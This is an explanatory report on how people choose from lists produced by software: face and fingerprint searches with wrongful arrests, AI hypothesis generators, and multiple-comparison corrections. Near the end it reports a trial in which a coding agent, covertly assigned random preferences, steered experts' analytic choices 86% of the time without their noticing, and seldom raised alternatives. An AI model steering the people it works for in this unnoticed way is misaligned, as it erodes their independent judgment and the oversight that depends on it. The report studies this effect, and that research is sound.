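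Testing AMIE on real patients is better than testing it on written puzzles, because real patients forget things and have ordinary illnesses. But the clinicians had access to AMIE's list before they wrote their own, so the two lists weren't independent, and their similar ratings have to be read with that in mind. AMIE's list may also have influenced some of the final diagnoses that the researchers used to score it. To find out what the list added, researchers would need a second group of patients whose clinicians received the transcript without the list.

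## When the right answer is not on the list: face and fingerprint searches

Police officers and passport officials search databases to find out whose face or fingerprint they have. Software compares the image with millions of records and lists the most similar ones, and an examiner decides whether any of them comes from the same person. Someone who isn't in the database can't appear on the list, however good the software is, but the search may still return a full list of other people. Researchers call this a *target-absent* list, and the examiner should reject everyone on it.

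### How a search makes its list

King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, written for a man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, describes how a face search usually works:

1. The software finds the face in the *probe image*, the picture of the unknown person.
2. It resizes the face and tries to improve the picture's quality.
3. It turns the face into a *template*, a mathematical description of its features.
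4. It compares this template with the stored templates of all the photographs in the database and gives each a similarity score.
5. It sorts the photographs by score and shows either a fixed number of them or all those above a cut-off.

Each company's algorithm scores candidates on its own scale. The score isn't a probability, and the highest-scoring photograph may show someone else. If the system always shows a fixed number of candidates, the list is full whether or not the person is in the database. If it shows only candidates above a cut-off score, the list can be empty, but a strict cut-off also removes some of the right people.

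Fingerprint searches rely on *minutiae*, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Companies have sold search software since the mid-1980s, but according to *First impressions matter* (2025), none has ever marketed it as able to identify who left a partial print at a crime scene.

A bigger database is more likely to contain the person sought, but it also contains more lookalikes. Suppose one stranger in ten million looks enough like the thief to fool an examiner. If these resemblances are independent, the chance that a database of *N* strangers contains at least one such lookalike is

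1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^N.

The chance that the database contains at least one lookalike is 9.5% for a million photographs and 99.3% for 49 million. The search then puts the lookalike near the top of the list, because it sorts by similarity. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, make the same point about forensic work in general, that a false match becomes more likely as the number of comparisons behind a single conclusion grows.

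### What target-absent lists do to the results

Suppose examiners carry out 1,000 searches, and the target is on the list in 450 of them.

| | Searches | Picked the right person | Picked a wrong person | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target on the list | 450 | 270 | 90 | 90 |
| Target not on the list | 550 | 0 | 220 | 330 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 310 | 420 |

The examiners are right in 600 cases (60%), including the 330 lists they correctly reject. But detectives act on the 580 identifications, and 310 of those (53%) are wrong. Most of the wrong identifications come from lists that don't contain the target.

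The share of the examiners' identifications that are wrong depends heavily on how often the target is on the list. If the examiners behaved as before, 29% of their identifications would be wrong with the target on 900 of the lists, and 86% with it on only 100. An error rate from a test in which the target is nearly always present is therefore a poor guide to police work, where the target may often be missing.

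Records from real cases give only a rough idea of how often the right person is missing from the list. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE) reports that examiners searched 11,812 crime-scene prints and found a possible association with someone in the database for about a fifth of them (2,429). The rest include prints from people who weren't in the database, prints from people the software failed to list, and prints too poor to judge. The database and software also mattered, since county and federal systems were nearly five times as likely to produce an association as the state system.

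### How well people choose

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists from the software that Australian passport officers used to catch applicants who already had a passport under another name. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar. In half the trials, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked photograph with an older one of the applicant. They shuffled the eight photographs, and participants had to pick the applicant or say that none matched.

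In the first experiment, 36 students were right in 45.1% of trials with adult faces and 39.0% with children's faces. In the second, participants had 18 seconds for each list:

| Group | People | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check lists as one of many duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who rejected every list without looking would have been right half the time, slightly more often than the passport officers, but would have caught no fraud. The officers had worked at the passport office for 8.2 years on average, and those who had worked there longer did no better. Individual passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% in accuracy, so choosing the right people for the job could help a lot.

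The specialists did about 25 percentage points better than the others when the target was absent from the list and 18 points better when it was present. They overlooked the target as often as everyone else, but they picked the wrong person less often. Because there were only seven specialists and no record of how good they were before their training, White and colleagues couldn't tell whether training, feedback or natural ability made the difference.

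In an older experiment with ten photographs chosen by researchers, people made errors only 30% of the time. White and colleagues think that aging explains part of the gap, because the passport photographs of the same person were taken years apart. But aging can't explain errors on target-absent lists, which contain no older photograph of the applicant. They attribute those errors to the software, which found closer lookalikes in its huge database than researchers could find by hand. One unplanned comparison fits this explanation. People did slightly better with non-white applicants (52.3%) than with white ones (48.1%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had fewer potential lookalikes for non-white applicants.

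White and colleagues suggest estimating the whole system's performance by halving the search algorithm's accuracy in benchmark tests. This is only a rough guide, because half the lists in their study contained the target and participants' scores depend on that proportion. By one estimate, only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and people tend to miss things that rarely appear. Search algorithms have also improved since 2015. A better algorithm lists the right person more often, but it may also find more convincing lookalikes when that person isn't in the database.

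Fingerprint examiners did much better in a more recent test. CSAFE (2025) reports that they made no false identifications. When the search listed the right candidate, they missed it only twice. But they also concluded that 41% of the test prints had no match, even though the source was in the database. In nearly all of those cases, the search must have failed to list the right person, and the examiners correctly rejected the candidates they saw. A conclusion of "no match" therefore doesn't mean that the person who left the print isn't in the database.

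The order of a list can affect even experienced examiners. Dror and colleagues (2012) ran fingerprint searches and shuffled the results before examiners saw them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) recounts that the examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared to be the computer's best match, although its position was random. Extra time isn't an error in itself, but it gives examiners more opportunity to find similarities in that print than in the others.

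### Why people underrate what is missing

The 1978 fault-tree study, reprinted as *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), is the research behind Spitzer and colleagues' point that a list of diagnoses can look complete when it isn't. People overlooked missing branches, and their judgments hardly changed when the researchers added detail to the branches they could see. But when the researchers split one cause into two branches, people judged it more important, although the diagram contained no new information about it.

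People seem to judge how likely a cause is partly by how much of the display it occupies, so they may give too little weight to causes that are left out. On a target-absent list, the real culprit is left out in the same way, and the examiner sees only wrong candidates. The examiner has to give enough weight to "none of these", which looks like just one more option. A suspect with several photographs in the database might also appear on the list more than once and, through the splitting effect, seem a more likely match. Participants in the fault-tree study estimated the likelihood of causes and did not compare faces, so the study can help explain why someone expects the answer to be on the list, but not why they mistake one face for another.

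### The Mayfield case

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), describes how the FBI identified the wrong man.

The FBI's computer searched millions of prints and listed 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The print under investigation had come from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose fingerprints weren't in the database, so all 20 candidates were wrong. An FBI examiner identified Mayfield as the source, a second examiner verified the identification, and their unit chief agreed.

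The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock but found nothing linking him to the attack. In April the Spanish police reported that his prints didn't match, and the FBI's examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident" in the match. The FBI arrested him on May 6. On May 19, a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI, and that same day the Spanish police identified Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day.

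The OIG found that ten minutiae in the print from Madrid were arranged much like those on both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. It considered such a close resemblance between two people extremely unusual, but searching an enormous database makes finding one more likely. After finding the ten similar points, the examiners began to reason backward from Mayfield's clear print and saw others in the smudged Madrid print that weren't there. The upper left part of the Madrid print didn't fit Mayfield's at all, and they explained this as a separate touch, perhaps by another finger or another person.

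Some outside experts blamed the error on too much faith in the computer. The OIG wasn't persuaded, because the first examiner had searched at least seven other prints from the Spanish police without identifying anyone. So he could reject a list, but he failed when the list lacked the true source and contained an exceptionally similar print.

The second examiner knew what the first had concluded. Some of the outside experts thought this had tainted the verification, but the OIG found no compelling evidence that it had, partly because the court's expert made the same mistake without any pressure to agree with a colleague. However, the court had asked the expert to review an identification the FBI had already made, so his error doesn't show what an examiner who didn't know the FBI's conclusion would have decided. The OIG recommended that the FBI adopt blind verification, in which the second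 examiner doesn't know the first one's answer, and that examiners record what they see in a crime-scene print before comparing it with a candidate's.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A Michigan State Police analyst used a poorly lit image from the store's video to search about 49 million photographs. According to King, the system ran two algorithms, and each returned 243 candidates. Robert Williams was ninth on one list and missing from the other. The listed photograph was from his expired driver's license. Neither algorithm returned his current license photograph, which was also in the database. A separate FBI search returned no candidates.

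Almost all of the 486 candidates had to be wrong, and if the database had no photograph of the thief, all of them were. The analyst picked Williams, even though she noted that the cap, shadows and angle hid features including the ears, hairline, eyebrows and jawline. A supervisor approved her choice within four minutes.

Detroit police then showed six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the same video, and she chose Williams. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners filed for Williams, alleges that she knew about the face search and looked at a still from the video while choosing, with the detective standing a few feet away. Her choice was weaker confirmation of the search than it seemed, because the algorithm had found Williams by his resemblance to the man in the video,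 and someone comparing his photograph with the same video would be likely to see a resemblance too.

Police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours. According to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face match. Fortune (2024) reported that the city agreed to pay him $300,000. The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), also requires Detroit police to follow new rules:

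- Officers may use face searches only to investigate certain violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, which would have ruled out this search.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the first examiner's choice.
- The report to the detective must list the probe image's flaws and say how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database. It must also warn that any result "will always be false" if the suspect has no photograph there.
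- Police need independent, reliable evidence before an arrest. A face match plus a lineup isn't enough.
- Lineups are only for witnesses who saw the suspect in person. Police also need independent evidence against the suspect before holding one, and the officer showing the photographs must not know who the suspect is.

Similar arrests have continued elsewhere. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen linked to the technology in recent years, including that of a man who told police he had been over 300 miles from the crime. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested a Tennessee woman at gunpoint while she was babysitting. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) reports that her lawsuit accuses police in Fargo,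 North Dakota, of having no corroborating evidence. These cases came to light because the people arrested could show they were innocent, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many searches police carry out.

A rule against relying on a match alone works only if police follow it. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, although he had not been at the bank. He says in his complaint that department policy already treated face matches only as leads. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, holding that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI conclusion (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

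### What safeguards can repair

Better search software reduces one kind of error, in which the target is in the database but not on the list. In August 2024, Biometric Update's *Innovatrics and Idemia top latent fingerprint biometric accuracy ranks* reported on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's tests of crime-scene fingerprint searches. The two leading systems ranked the right print first in 96.5% of searches. But a hit rate like this counts only searches for people who are in the database.

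A more informative measure sets the cut-off so that only 1% of searches for people who aren't in the database return a candidate. On an FBI dataset, the best system then missed 7.95% of the people who were in the database. At those rates, 500 searches for people in the database would return the right person about 460 times, and 500 searches for people not in it would return a lookalike about five times. Police with a blurry image may prefer a lenient cut-off or none at all, because a strict one would often leave them with no leads. They then depend on the examiner to reject the lookalikes.

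Examiners can also work in an order that makes backward reasoning harder. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023) describes a police unit whose examiners finish analyzing a crime-scene mark before they see any candidates, and never see the candidates' names. The unit is also considering hiding the computer's scores and shuffling the list, but there is little research on whether that would help. Shuffling could stop examiners from favoring the top candidate, but every candidate on a target-absent list would still be wrong.

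A blind second examination removes the influence of the first examiner's conclusion. In the invented example, suppose a second examiner confirms 80% of the 270 right identifications and 30% of the 310 wrong ones. That leaves 216 right and 93 wrong, so the share that are wrong falls from 53% to 30%. But if the lookalikes are so convincing that the second examiner confirms 70% of the wrong ones, the share falls only to 50%. In both cases, the second examiner fails to confirm 54 right identifications. Detroit's rules require a second examiner but don't say that the examination must be blind, so it may not be independent.

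Another proposal is to mix in *fillers*, prints that the laboratory knows don't match, so that picking one reveals an error. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) tested this on people acting as examiners. They declared a match with the suspect in 27.3% of trials with fillers and 48.2% without, but fillers didn't make them better at telling matching prints from non-matching ones. Fillers seem to have made them more reluctant to name the suspect, whether or not the suspect was the source. That could still be worthwhile where most lists lack the target, since there are then more chances to prevent a false identification than to lose a correct one.

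These checks add no information from outside the images. Phone records, a confirmed alibi or DNA can expose a lookalike that every examiner would accept, but the outside evidence has to concern the crime itself. The FBI learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case, and the OIG concluded that such facts contributed to the laboratory's reluctance to reconsider after the Spanish police objected. One examiner admitted that they might have been more skeptical of a match to someone without that background.

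## Choosing among hypotheses and analyses drawn from data

Researchers can eventually check a diagnosis against the patient's actual disease, or a fingerprint match against the print's true source. Other systems propose patterns in data, or explanations for them, before anyone knows the answer. They may suggest what distinguishes fake hotel reviews from real ones, or which existing drug could slow a cancer. Nobody can measure the coverage of such a list of hypotheses when it appears, so a person has to choose from it without knowing whether it contains several right answers or none.

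### How a system draws hypotheses from data

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Literature Meets Data*, built a generator that learns from both labeled examples and research papers. One of its tasks is to find out what separates genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The part that works from data has four steps:

1. A language model reads a few labeled reviews and proposes hypotheses, for instance that a review mentioning the writer's earlier stays at similar hotels is more likely to be genuine.
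2. The model labels those reviews again, guided by one hypothesis at a time, and the system scores each hypothesis by how often the labels are right.
3. The system goes through the remaining reviews, and the best-scoring hypotheses each produce a label for every one. If enough of these labels are wrong, the review goes into a pool of failures.
4. When the pool is full, the model proposes new hypotheses to explain the failures. The system keeps the 20 best hypotheses, empties the pool and continues.

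The score is not simply accuracy:

score = share labeled correctly + α × √(log t / n)

Here *n* is the number of examples used to test the hypothesis, *t* is the number of examples processed so far, and α sets the weight of the second term, which gives a larger bonus to hypotheses tested on fewer examples. With α = 0.5 and t = 100, a hypothesis that was right on 75 of 100 examples scores 0.86, and one that was right on 14 of 20 scores 0.94. It makes sense to keep testing the second one, but someone who read the score as a measure of truth would pick it over the first, even though it was right on a smaller share of its examples.

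Liu and colleagues also collect up to ten papers on the topic, which the model summarizes and uses to propose hypotheses. They combine this literature-based method with the data-based one in two ways. In the first, the model rewrites each new hypothesis several times, alternating between the failures and the papers as its source. In the second, the system merges two finished lists, taking the best-scoring hypotheses from the data and a random selection from the papers. Selecting at random can keep hypotheses that score poorly on the available examples but may do better on other data.

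*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) leaves more of the work to people. It examines how American judges decide whom to jail before trial. An algorithm that saw only the defendants' mugshots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions, but nobody could tell what it was responding to. So the researchers generated pairs of artificial faces, changing one face gradually until the algorithm's prediction changed, and asked people to describe the difference. Other people then rated real mugshots for the features described, so that the researchers could test whether those features predicted the judges' decisions. They found that judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well-groomed or had fuller faces.

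In this procedure the machine finds a pattern and people describe it. Their description can be wrong, which is why the ratings of real mugshots matter. A feature that predicts a judge's decision also doesn't necessarily cause it, because a well-groomed defendant, for example, may also have a better lawyer.

### Whether the hypotheses help

Liu and colleagues tested their hypotheses on 60 people recruited online. Half saw three hypotheses while they judged 14 texts each, and the other half saw none. Accuracy in distinguishing human-written stories from those written by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 73.1% with the hypotheses and 58.9% without them. For identifying fake hotel reviews, it was 64.6% with them and 57.1% without. Both differences were statistically significant, the second only narrowly (p = 0.04).

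Participants said they used at least one of the hypotheses for more than 90% of the texts. For the stories, the most popular hypothesis was that people write more conversationally and AI more formally. That may have been a good clue in 2024, but this kind of hypothesis can stop working when the next model comes out.

This is evidence of augmentation but not of complementarity, since Liu and colleagues didn't compare the assisted people with the model working alone on the same texts. The researchers, rather than the participants, also chose the three hypotheses, partly by judgment and partly by removing hypotheses from the full list one at a time to see which removals lowered the model's accuracy most. The removal test requires texts whose origin is already known, which a scientist with a new question doesn't have.

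When people don't know which hypotheses are correct, they have to judge them by how they sound. Liu and colleagues asked 30 people with graduate degrees in the social sciences to rate hypotheses about fake reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. Those from NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents, scored 3.65 for plausibility and 3.01 for novelty. But when GPT-4o mini used them to label reviews from new sources, it was right only 53.0% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. The refined hypotheses from Liu and colleagues' own generator scored 4.21 for plausibility and 2.85 for novelty, and with them the model was right 77.8% of the time. The plausibility ratings therefore favored the hypotheses that worked better, but the novelty ratings didn't help identify them.

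In laboratory science, an experiment can eventually show whether a hypothesis is right. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a Google system that generates research hypotheses, criticizes them, ranks them in a tournament of paired comparisons and rewrites the best ones. The system proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose some of these drugs for laboratory tests, and some of those tested inhibited leukemia cells at concentrations that doctors could use in patients. This confirms an effect on cells in a dish, but not that the drugs would work as treatments. The results are also little evidence of how well the experts chose, because nobody knows how the drugs they passed over would have performed.

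### Why the most striking candidate is often wrong

Experiments also produce errors, which accumulate when there are many candidates. Suppose a system proposes 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and researchers test them all. At the conventional 5% threshold, each false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing, and if the tests have 80% *power*, each true hypothesis has an 80% chance.

| | Hypotheses | Pass on average |
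|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 8 |
| False | 90 | 4.5 |
| Total | 100 | 12.5 |

Suppose 100 hypotheses, 10 of them true, are tested at a 5% threshold with 80% power. On average, 8 true hypotheses and 4.5 false ones will pass, so 36% of those that pass will be false. The threshold limits only how many of the false hypotheses pass. The share of passing hypotheses that are false also depends on how many of the candidates were true. If only one of the 100 were true, 86% of the hypotheses that passed would be false. A passing result is therefore less believable when a generator produces more hypotheses but no more true ones.

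The arithmetic is the same as for face searches with many target-absent lists. Here, though, nobody knows how many of the 100 are true.

A second problem with choosing the candidate with the largest estimated effect is that the estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose ten changes to a website would each raise sales by exactly 2%, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the ten estimates will be about 5% on average. The change with that estimate does work, but it would be chosen mostly because its estimate happened to be high, and it should be expected to raise sales by only 2%.

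Liu and colleagues report that combining literature with data beats data alone by an average of 3.37 percentage points on texts from new sources. But they tried three ways of combining the two, and this average uses whichever did best for each model and dataset, so someone who had to choose one method in advance couldn't have counted on that gain. Only merging paper-based hypotheses with unrefined ones from the data did better than data alone overall, by about 1.9 points. The other two methods did 3.1 and 3.5 points worse.

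People can also run many tests without noticing. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen and colleagues (2018) had people explore charts and report any insights. The data were artificial, so the researchers knew which patterns were real, and more than 60% of the reported insights were false. Someone who looks through fifty charts and reports three patterns has made at least fifty comparisons, because the charts that seemed uninteresting also count as tests, although nobody records them.

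### What the remedies guarantee

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, gave the standard method for limiting how many false hypotheses end up among those that pass. The *false discovery rate* is the average share of false hypotheses among the ones accepted, where a batch with none accepted counts as zero. The method uses each test's *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. For *m* hypotheses and a chosen rate *q*, it works as follows:

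1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the *k*-th p-value the limit k × q / m.
3. Find the last p-value in the order that is at or below its limit.
4. Accept that hypothesis and every one before it.

With 100 hypotheses and q = 10%, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. The smallest p-values might be these:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | Yes |
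| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.003 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.004 | No |
| 5 | 0.0046 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.0055 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.0090 | 0.007 | No |

If all the later p-values exceed their limits too, the method accepts the first six hypotheses. That includes the fourth, even though its p-value exceeded its limit, because a later one met its limit. The older Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 here and leaves only the first hypothesis. It is stricter because it limits the chance of accepting even one false hypothesis.

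The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also under some kinds of positive dependence. If the dependence could take any form, the researchers have to divide *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.2 for 100 hypotheses. They also have to count every hypothesis tested, including those that a generator tried and dropped.

Like the coverage of a conformal list, the rate is an average for the whole set of accepted hypotheses, and it doesn't carry over to the ones a person then picks out. Suppose 20 hypotheses pass and two of them are false. A scientist who can run only two follow-up experiments might choose the two most surprising results, and both could be the false ones. Surprising results are more likely than the rest to be false because earlier evidence pointed the other way.

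*Held-out data* deal with this better. The researchers set aside part of the data before the search starts, let the machine and the people search the rest however they like, and then test the chosen hypothesis on the part they set aside. Since the held-out data had no influence on the choice, a false hypothesis has only the usual 5% chance of passing, no matter how many others were considered. Picking the largest effect in the search also doesn't exaggerate the estimate from the held-out data. If the search ends with five finalists, the researchers have to correct only for those five tests, not for the thousands of hypotheses they searched before.

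In the example with 100 hypotheses, suppose the researchers retest all those that passed, using fresh data and the same threshold and power. On average, 6.4 of the 8 true hypotheses and 0.2 of the 4.5 false ones pass again. The share that is false falls from 36% to about 3%, but 1.6 true hypotheses fail the second test.

That calculation assumes a second dataset as large as the first. Researchers who must split their existing data lose power, because each half gives noisier estimates. A test with 80% power on the full data has about 51% on half of it. Zgraggen and colleagues found that correcting for every chart a person had looked at worked about as well as using held-out data. Researchers could then avoid splitting their data if their software recorded the charts they viewed.

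The guarantee also lasts only as long as the held-out data stay unseen. A team that adjusts a hypothesis after a disappointing test and retests it on the same held-out data has started to search those data too. If the data are public, a language model's training data may include the held-out cases or papers about them. Data from the same source also share quirks, so a pattern peculiar to one hospital will pass a test on that hospital's held-out patients. This is why Liu and colleagues put most weight on reviews from other websites and cities.

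### Four choices settled by a coin flip

All of this assumes that the researchers have settled how to analyze the data. Often several analyses are defensible, and they give different answers. Four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses of one hypothesis. If a false hypothesis had an independent 5% chance of passing under each, it would pass at least one of them 56% of the time. The real figure is lower because analyses of the same data overlap. But an analyst who tries several and keeps the best-looking one still makes a false positive more likely, and correcting for the number of hypotheses doesn't account for this.

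AI agents that write and run the code now take part in these choices. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial of how far experts follow these agents. Its 50 participants all had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. The trial used one realistic task to test the usual assumption, described in Anthropic's summary *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

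The participants analyzed invented data from a farming cooperative that offered its members a voluntary advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), the service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth expanding, and the board hadn't said what it meant by productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options for each choice:

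| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | How farms changed after joining, relative to farms that didn't join | Farms that joined against farms that didn't, adjusted for their differences |
| Farms to assess | Only those enrolled | The full membership |
| Weight | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |

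Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, as 新智元 notes, so the choices largely determined whether the service met the board's standard.

Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favor for each choice and for the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told it to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know this, and according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report on the German AI site KIberblick, none of them guessed.

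On the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent's option 86% of the time. With no influence, the figure would have been 50%, because the coin flips had nothing to do with the data or the participants' views. Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered four measures of the agent's effect, each of them a difference in percentage points:

| What they measured | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
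|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Switching sides after already taking one | 53 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |

People chose an option 72 points more often when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. The second row covers people who had already stated a view. KIberblick reports that they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them.

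The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker, and with only 50 participants it could be zero or quite large. But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue could be predicted from the coin flips for those choices, without any information about the participants. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

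Most of these participants probably had no view for the agent to change. According to KIberblick, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent also seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. In effect, it gave people one option when it should have given them two.

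Herdagdelen and colleagues found that participants could mostly recall their choices afterward, and that over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When participants had to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, some nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A board reading these justifications could not have told where the reasoning came from.

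### How much to make of the 86%

The evidence left both options open, so the participants neither made mistakes in the usual sense nor showed automation bias. It is reasonable for someone without a view to accept a sound argument. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't separate people who were persuaded from people who merely went along.

The 86% also comes from an agent instructed to take sides. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) discusses an essay in which the management scholar Nicolai Foss warns against reading the figure as the rate at which experts generally defer. An ordinary agent might argue less firmly, or lay out both options if asked. The study used only one task, nothing depended on the result, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan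 after the first 17 participants had started, which protects less against adjusting the analysis to fit the data than registering it beforehand. However, an effect of 72 points is hard to produce that way.

Neither experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence on analysts, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. With 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

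Expertise did seem to matter in a smaller study where answers could be plainly wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and got less done as a result. Expertise may help people notice an error but matter much less when the agent's option is one they could have chosen themselves.

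The agent also seems to have improved the work in other respects. IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses done with it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without any AI, and that the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. The comparison group had only 11 people, who had chosen to work without AI, so differences between the people could explain part of the gap. Still, a cooperative that banned the agent to keep its analysts independent might well end up with more mistakes in their analyses.

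### When several approvals amount to one

Independence matters most when an organization relies on how many analysts agree. Three analysts who reach the same conclusion separately provide stronger evidence than one. The three FBI examiners who agreed about Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint did not work independently, because the later ones knew what the first had concluded. Analysts who never speak to each other can also lack independence if they all use the same agent.

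Herdagdelen and colleagues also ran the agent without any assigned preferences, and it chose the same combination of options in 91% of 123 simulated runs. The amplified preferences in the trial varied from person to person, so they largely canceled out across the 50 participants, whereas an ordinary agent's preferences would push everyone in the same direction.

Suppose three analysts choose between two equally defensible options, and each independently picks the one the agent prefers 86% of the time. All three will agree in 64% of cases (0.86³ + 0.14³), compared with 25% if each flipped a coin. To someone who doesn't know about the agent, the agreement looks like a sign that the evidence favors one option.

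The loss can also be put as a number of independent opinions. For *n* judgments with correlation ρ (rho) between any two of them, a standard formula gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If the agent's preference is as arbitrary as a coin flip, the choices of any two people who follow it 86% of the time have a correlation of 0.52. Three analysts then count as about 1.5 independent ones. A hundred count as 1.9, and adding more would never bring the total to two. The real correlation is probably lower with an agent that argues less firmly, but any positive correlation limits the total in this way.

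According to Heil, Foss concludes that organizations should distinguish several approvals from several independent evaluations. If three departments recommend the same investment after using the same AI system, they may agree because of premises that none of them examined. An ordinary review may miss this because, as KIberblick points out, a reviewer who looks for errors has nothing to object to when the choice was defensible.

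Shared premises could also spread through a research field. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. One in five respondents, and 39% of the economists, used a coding agent more than once a week. Of these frequent users, 86% used Claude Code and 31% used OpenAI's Codex, and many used more than one agent. Anthropic had recruited respondents for a study that offered access to its paid accounts, so the survey probably overstates Claude Code's share. Even so, researchers who build on each other's results may soon have to check which agent produced them.

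Disagreement among human analysts is useful because it can show how much an answer depends on the analysis. Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. If all 73 teams had used one agent that nearly always makes the same choices, their estimates might have agreed closely and hidden this dependence.

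Agents don't always give the same results when run again, however. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) presents a paper by Serafin Grundl in which AI systems and economists worked on the same causal questions. Their typical estimates were similar, and extreme estimates were more common among the economists, but estimates from different runs of the same AI models still varied substantially. So the 91% may partly reflect a task with clearly marked choices. An organization can measure how much an agent varies on the organization's own tasks by running it several times from the start and comparing the choices.

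Grundl also had AI models review the analyses, and every reviewer model ranked the human economists last. The humans may have done worse, but Liu and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favor their own writing, so a second AI's approval may not be an independent check either.

Several remedies only require people to change the order of their steps or write more down. Analysts can note which option they lean toward before they ask the agent, as KIberblick suggests, so that they can compare this independent judgment with their final one. They can also record which alternatives the agent raised and which they examined themselves. Designers could have the agent argue for both options.

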